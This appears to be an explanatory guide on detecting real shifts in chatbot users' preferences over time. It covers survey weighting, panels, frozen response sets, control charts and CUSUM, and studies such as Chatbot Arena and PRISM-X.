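Another approach is to train a model to predict what percentage of people chose each answer. Kohli did this with short text passages, each labelled by 100 people. The model was no less accurate than one trained on majority votes, and its uncertainty correlated more strongly with how divided people were (0.64 compared with 0.49). About ten people per passage were enough to learn most of the percentages, but finding out which passages divided people took 20 to 50. Some of the prompts in *Community Alignment* have enough judgements to start trying this approach.

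A chatbot with such a model could detect that people disagree about a question, then ask the user which kind of answer they want or offer both. This needs no demographic profile, and it works for Catholic users whether or not they want a secular reply. For behaviour that has to be the same for every user, the developer still needs a vote, and a 52% majority from a weighted sample is too narrow to decide it.

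## Detecting shifts in user preferences over time

A survey measures what people want when they answer it. To find out whether the answers still hold, a developer can repeat the survey, perhaps once a month, and look for a preference shift, which is a real change in what a fixed population of users prefers. But survey results can also change for three other reasons.

| What changed | Example | How to isolate it |
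|---|---|---|
| People's preferences | Users who liked long answers now like short ones | Ask the same people in each wave |
| Who answered | More phone users reply this month | Use the same quotas and weights in every wave |
| The question | "Concise" replaces "short" | Keep the wording, or run both versions together for one wave |
| The responses | The latest model writes better short answers | Include a frozen set of prompts and responses in every wave |

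### When the total moves but nobody changes

Suppose 70% of a chatbot's phone users prefer short answers, compared with 40% of its computer users. The company surveys 1,000 people a month, half from each group, so overall 55% prefer short answers. To spot unusual months, it uses a control chart, which plots each month's result against two limits, usually three standard errors above and below the normal result. The standard error is sqrt(0.55 × 0.45 / 1,000), or 1.57 points, so the limits are 50.3% and 59.7%. If nothing changes, random error will put only about one month in 370 outside them.

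In a month when phone users make up 70% of respondents, the overall figure rises to 61% and triggers an alert because the mix of respondents has changed, even though no one's preferences have.

| | Phone users | Computer users | Total preferring short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer short answers | 70% | 40% | |
| Share of first wave | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| Share of second wave | 70% | 30% | 61% |
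| Weight in second wave | 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71 | 0.5 / 0.3 = 1.67 | 55% |

Weighting the second wave back to the original mix returns the total to 55%. The weights reduce the effective sample size to 840, so that wave's limits should widen slightly, to 49.8% and 60.2%.

The same correction separates a real change in preferences from a change in who answered. If computer users' support for short answers had also risen, from 40% to 45%, the raw total would be 62.5% and the weighted total 57.5%. Of the 7.5-point rise in the raw total, 2.5 points would come from people changing their minds and 5 from the different mix of respondents.

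If phone users really have grown to 70% of the company's customers, then 61% is the right figure for what its users want now. But each group still wants what it wanted before, so the company can reweight the preference comparisons it has instead of collecting new ones.

### Phantom swings in the 2012 election

Weighting corrects for a change in who responds only if the weights cover the characteristics that changed, and age and gender may not be enough. *The Mythical Swing Voter*, by Gelman, Goel and colleagues, examines polls from the 2012 American presidential election. Barack Obama led Mitt Romney by 51% to 42% in a Pew survey in mid-September. In early October, after Obama's poor first debate, the two were tied at 46%. But the share of respondents who remembered voting for the Republican in 2008 had risen from 32% to 37%. Either the debate had changed how people remembered voting, or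 more Republicans were answering the survey.

Surveying a separate sample each time can't show whether people changed their minds or different people responded. *Don't believe the bounce* (2016) describes a panel that can, made up of people who answered surveys on their Xbox consoles, including 83,283 who had responded at least once before the first presidential debate of 2012. Obama's support still fell sharply after each day's answers were weighted by demographics and state, but most of the fall disappeared when party, ideology and past vote were added to the weighting. Fewer than 2% of respondents changed their preference in the last month of the campaign, and changes in which party's supporters responded explained two-thirds of the apparent swings.

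Even a very unrepresentative panel can reveal whether opinions are moving. This one was 93% male, but its members had stated their party and ideology when they joined, which made the correction possible. A chatbot company could likewise ask new panel members how much they trust AI and how satisfied they are with the product, then weight later waves by those first answers. Weighting by current satisfaction would remove real changes in satisfaction along with the false ones.

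### Changing the question without breaking the trend

Small changes to a survey can move its results by several percentage points, as the experiment with five versions of one labelling screen found. The safest policy is to keep the wording, options and layout the same. When a question has to change, the company can give the old version to a random half of the respondents in one wave and the new version to the other half. If 55% choose short answers under the old wording and 59% under the new, the company needs to subtract 4 points from later results to compare them with earlier ones.

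That correction has its own random error, which affects every later comparison with the old series. With 500 people in each half, the margin of error is about 6 points, which makes the correction nearly useless. With 2,000 in each half, the margin is about 3 points. A company that wants to track small changes needs a much larger sample than usual in the wave when it changes the question.

### Judging the same models for a year

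If every survey wave compares the company's latest models, a change in the results may come from the models rather than from users' preferences. To avoid this, the company can save a fixed set of prompts with their responses, perhaps 40 pairs, and include them in every wave alongside current ones.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* that people's verdicts can shift even when the models stay the same. They analysed 1.26 million votes cast on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) from May 2023 to August 2024, each comparing two models whose versions had not changed. On average, voters judged both answers bad in 17.1% of comparisons, and that share rose steadily.

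| Comparison | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
|---|---|
| Same pair of models | 1.71 points |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 points |
| Same voter judging the same pair | 2.30 points |
| Newcomers' first votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 points |

The rise appears within individual voters, so a simple change in who was voting can't explain it, although the site identified voters by network address, which several people can share. Harder prompts don't seem to explain it either, since the rise was still 1.30 points a month among easy English prompts. The researchers had only labels for the prompts, not the text, so they can't exclude a subtler change in what people asked.

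Voters' choices between the two answers were much steadier. In 2024, which accounts for 92% of the votes, the stronger model's share of decisive votes had no trend. It had fallen by several points in 2023, but that year had far fewer votes and a small set of early models. So people increasingly rejected both answers without changing their minds about which was better. Chen and colleagues think better models raised people's standards, but they can't separate this from other changes over the same months, or tell whether voters expected more or noticed more faults.

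A response that people accepted in 2023 might have failed in 2024, so pooling the two years' labels mixes two standards. This is a good reason to prefer comparisons between responses to verdicts such as "acceptable" in training data. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) addresses a faster version of the problem, in which people score an AI agent's behaviour as it happens and their standards drift. It compares only scores given within a few seconds of each other and treats small differences as ties. A survey can similarly compare only ratings given in the same sitting.

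Researchers can also use frozen responses to correct absolute ratings. Chen and colleagues found that, for 18 unchanged models, "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month on comparisons involving each model. When they subtracted the monthly changes on comparisons that didn't include that model, the average rise fell to 0.19 points. A company could use the same method to check whether its model has got worse or its users have become harder to please. It should keep the uncorrected figure too, because users who expect more really are less satisfied.

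### How many people to ask

To have an 80% chance of detecting a change between two waves, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a survey of new people each time needs:

people per wave = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two percentages, written as decimals. If the same people answer both surveys, the number falls, because each person's lasting tastes cancel out of the comparison. The new number is the original multiplied by 1 minus the correlation between people's two answers.

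| Change to detect | New people each wave | Same people, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 52% | 9,800 | 3,920 |
| 50% to 53% | 4,350 | 1,740 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,560 | 625 |
| 50% to 60% | 385 | 155 |

With 1,000 new people in each wave, the company in the earlier example could reliably detect only changes of about 6 points or more from one month to the next. Unequal weights raise all these numbers in proportion to the design effect.

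On an evenly split question, a correlation of 0.6 between people's first and second answers means that 80% of them give the same answer both times. Answers to preference comparisons may be less consistent. The ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68% of their choices after three days. At that rate, the correlation would be 0.36, and detecting a 3-point change would require a panel of about 2,790 people.

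### Panels shrink and learn

A panel needs more people at the start than the table shows, because some won't come back. In *PRISM-X*, 530 of the original 1,500 people returned after nearly two years. At that rate, a panel would have to start with about 4,900 people to end with 1,740. That is more than each wave would need if the survey recruited new people every time, but the panel still takes fewer interviews over the two waves, about 6,700 instead of 8,700.

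Dropout can also create a false trend. Suppose 55% of 1,000 panel members prefer short answers, and 80% of them return for the second wave, compared with 60% of those who prefer long answers. The second wave will show 62% preferring short answers, even if nobody has changed their mind. Comparing the returning members only with their own earlier answers, which would also give 62%, removes the false trend, but the company still doesn't know whether the people who left have changed their minds.

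Taking part in repeated surveys can also change how people answer, which survey researchers call panel conditioning. Someone who has compared responses every month for a year may notice faults they would once have missed, or may have learned to finish faster. On Chatbot Arena, votes from people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.6 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" than other votes in the same month. Frequent voters may have been fussier from the start, so this doesn't prove that voting made them harsher.

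A rotating panel helps with both problems. If a quarter of each wave is new, the company can compare newcomers with returning members who answered the same questions in the same month. A difference between their answers after weighting is a sign of dropout or conditioning, since both groups have lived through the same events.

### Separating changed minds from inconsistent answers

Even in a perfect panel, some people will change their answers for no lasting reason. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of the choices in up to five sessions over two weeks. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. On average, those 404 people departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, most often on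 the hardest choices.

Some people relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired. Keswani and colleagues point out that a developer should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but can't distinguish the two from people's choices alone. For the least consistent people, a model trained on one session usually made more errors the later the session it was tested on.

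A developer can subtract the ordinary inconsistency with the same formula that separates errors from real differences between two people. Here s is how often people repeat an answer after a week, when few will have really changed, and y is how often they repeat it after a year:

share who really changed = (s − y) / (2s − 1)

If 85% of respondents repeat their answer after a week and 75% after a year, about 14% have changed their minds over the year. The overall split of answers may hardly change, because people can switch in both directions. These switches matter little to a company with one model for everyone, but a company that adapts its model to each user would need new answers from the users who switched.

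### Slow changes and too many charts

Checking one wave at a time is a slow way to find a small change. If support for short answers rises from 55% to 57% and stays there, a wave of 1,000 people has only about a 4% chance of crossing the upper limit, so the alarm will take two years of monthly surveys on average. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, finds small changes sooner by adding up evidence across waves:

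new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + z − k)

Here z is how many standard errors the latest result lies above the normal level. The constant k, called the slack, stops small random differences from building up. The alarm sounds when the sum passes a threshold, h. A second sum tracks falls in the same way. SigmaXL's *CUSUM ARL* uses 0.5 for k and 5 for h by default.

Suppose support rises by half a point every month. Leaving out random error, the chart develops like this:

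| Wave | Result | Standard errors above 55% | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.5% | 0.32 | 0 |
| 2 | 56.0% | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 56.5% | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 57.0% | 1.27 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 57.5% | 1.59 | 2.45 |
| 6 | 58.0% | 1.91 | 3.86 |
| 7 | 58.5% | 2.22 | 5.58 |

The sum passes 5 in the seventh month. The ordinary chart wouldn't sound an alarm until the tenth, when support reached 60%.

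SAS, a statistics software company, describes how to choose h and k using the average number of samples before an alarm, which should be large when nothing has changed and small after a shift. With the default settings, false alarms occur about once in 465 waves, and a lasting shift of one standard error takes about ten waves to detect. Lowering h to 4 shortens detection to about eight waves but increases false alarms to about one in 168 waves.

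These rates assume that random sampling is the only reason waves differ. On Chatbot Arena, allowing for shocks that affected a whole week's votes raised the standard error of the main trend from 0.07 to 0.18. News stories and changes to a website can affect everyone who answers in the same week, and surveying more people doesn't average out those effects. A company should run the survey for several waves before setting limits. If the weighted results vary more than the formula predicts, it should base the limits on the observed variation.

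Tracking more groups produces more false alarms. A company that tracks five questions in ten countries has 50 charts. If each chart has a 0.27% chance of a false alarm per wave, each wave has a 13% chance of at least one. Moving the limits from three standard errors to four reduces this to about one wave in 316, but in a country with 100 respondents, a result would then have to move by about 20 percentage points to trigger an alarm.

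Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 people who work on such systems. The practitioners said that alert thresholds were hard to set and that frequent alerts wore them out. A sensible compromise is to choose two or three main results in advance and let only those trigger action. When another chart triggers an alert, the company can ask the same question again in the same country with new respondents, since a chance result will probably not recur.

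### What changed between 2023 and 2025

PRISM-X has an unusually long record of what the same people want from AI. Among the 530 people who took both surveys, the share who used language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one fell from 19.4% to 2.1%. Their stated preferences changed much less. Kirk and colleagues showed each person their own 2023 description of ideal AI behaviour, and 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences.

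When invited to revise the description, 46.8% of people did, changing 121 characters on average. The researchers used a language model to extract the topics from both versions and sorted them into 20 themes. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found that only one theme had become significantly more common. This was the desire for guidance tailored to the user, which rose from 42.2% of people in 2023 to 49.8% in 2025.

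The method probably understates change, because keeping an old description is easier than writing a new one, and anyone who made no edits counts as having exactly the same preferences as before. The descriptions were also general, so they could miss more specific changes. A person can want an honest and polite AI in both years but change their mind about how long its answers should be. The survey itself may have caused the rise in wanting tailored guidance, since people revised their descriptions after spending most of an hour judging which models felt personalised.

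Even so, if most people had reversed their views, they would probably not still endorse the old ones. Together with the Arena results, this suggests that people's broad wishes stayed fairly stable while they came to expect better answers.

### How quickly do preference data go out of date?

The most direct evidence comes from PRISM-X, in which models trained on ratings nearly two years old still beat the model without that training. The study did not test a model trained on fresh ratings, so nobody knows how much better new data would have been.

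Most research on methods for handling changing preferences uses simulations. *PEARL* (2026) gradually reversed the preferences of 75% of its simulated users over three rounds of training, and every method it tested did much worse during those rounds. In *PREFER* (2026), models that kept learning from feedback lagged behind a changing preference because users give feedback only after seeing a response. These results show how methods perform when preferences change quickly, but not whether real users' preferences change that quickly.

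One simple remedy is to give old comparisons less weight. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes research in which exponentially reducing the weight of old data limited the harm from changing preferences, while standard DPO got worse. If each comparison loses 10% of its weight a month, a year-old comparison counts 28% as much as a new one, and a two-year-old comparison counts 8% as much.

Reducing the weight of older ratings throws away useful data when preferences haven't changed. At a fast enough rate, PRISM's ratings would have lost almost all their influence while they were still improving a model. It makes more sense to base the rate on how answers to a fixed set of survey items change over time, and to do so separately for each topic, because people's views on political neutrality may change after an election while their taste in recipes stays the same.

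### When the product causes the shift

A product can change the preferences that its developer is trying to measure. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial, conducted with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to talk about personal matters, non-personal matters or anything they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues with.

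| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

Everyone used ChatGPT and answered the same questions twice, so neither the survey nor the month's news can easily explain why only two groups changed. Across all three, the share who would choose a human for such conversations fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (People could choose both.)

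If a company trained its next model on the second survey, the model might invite more personal conversations, which could shift users' preferences further in the same direction. Each survey would be accurate, and each new model would suit its users better than the last, but the company would be partly responsible for what those users wanted.

A preference can also fade with use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a model that behaved more like a friend or more like a tool. People talked to it every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study. After the first conversation, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging out of 100. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people's sadness when conversations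 ended grew over the month, and grew faster with the friendly versions. People never found those versions significantly more helpful. A survey taken only after the first conversation would have overstated how much people would like the friendly model after a month and missed their growing attachment to it.

A company can measure how much a new model changes users' preferences by keeping a random group on the old model for a few months and surveying users of both models. Suppose the share who want warmer replies rises from 50% to 56% among people with the new model, and from 50% to 51% among those with the old one. The new model then caused about 5 points of the 6-point rise. Comparing the new model's heaviest users with everyone else wouldn't work, because people who already like warm replies may use it more.

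### When to investigate, collect again or retrain

If one of the main results triggers an alarm, the company should investigate before starting a training run. It first checks whether the wording, layout or recruitment changed, then recalculates the result with fixed survey weights. If the shift remains, the company looks at the frozen set and the returning panel, and repeats the question with new respondents.

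| What the checks find | What to do |
|---|---|
| The shift disappears with fixed weights | Fix the recruitment, or reweight the old comparisons if the user base has really changed |
| The shift began when the question changed | Run both versions together and correct the series |
| Results moved for current responses but not frozen ones | Examine the new model |
| People rate frozen responses lower but rank them as before | Collect new labels for what is acceptable, and keep the comparisons |
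| Returning people now choose differently between frozen responses, and new respondents do too | Collect new comparisons on that subject |
| Only people with the new model changed | Decide whether the change is good for them before training on it |

New comparisons justify retraining only if the current reward model predicts them badly. The frozen pairs provide a fair test, as long as the company keeps them out of the training data. Suppose the reward model correctly predicted 68% of people's choices on these pairs in the first wave and predicts 64% now. With 2,000 choices in each wave, the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. Careless answers could produce the same fall, so the company should also check that people who see a pair twice still make the same choice as often as before. Testing on pairs from the latest models would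 be less reliable, because better models tend to produce responses that are harder to choose between, which makes people's choices harder to predict even when their preferences stay the same.

If the reward model fails this test, the company can retrain it on old and new comparisons together, giving the old ones less weight on subjects where preferences have changed. Before releasing the new model, the company should have people who supplied none of the data compare it with the old one without knowing which is which. If the shift concerns something people may tire of, such as warmth or humour, these evaluators should use both models for several weeks before choosing.
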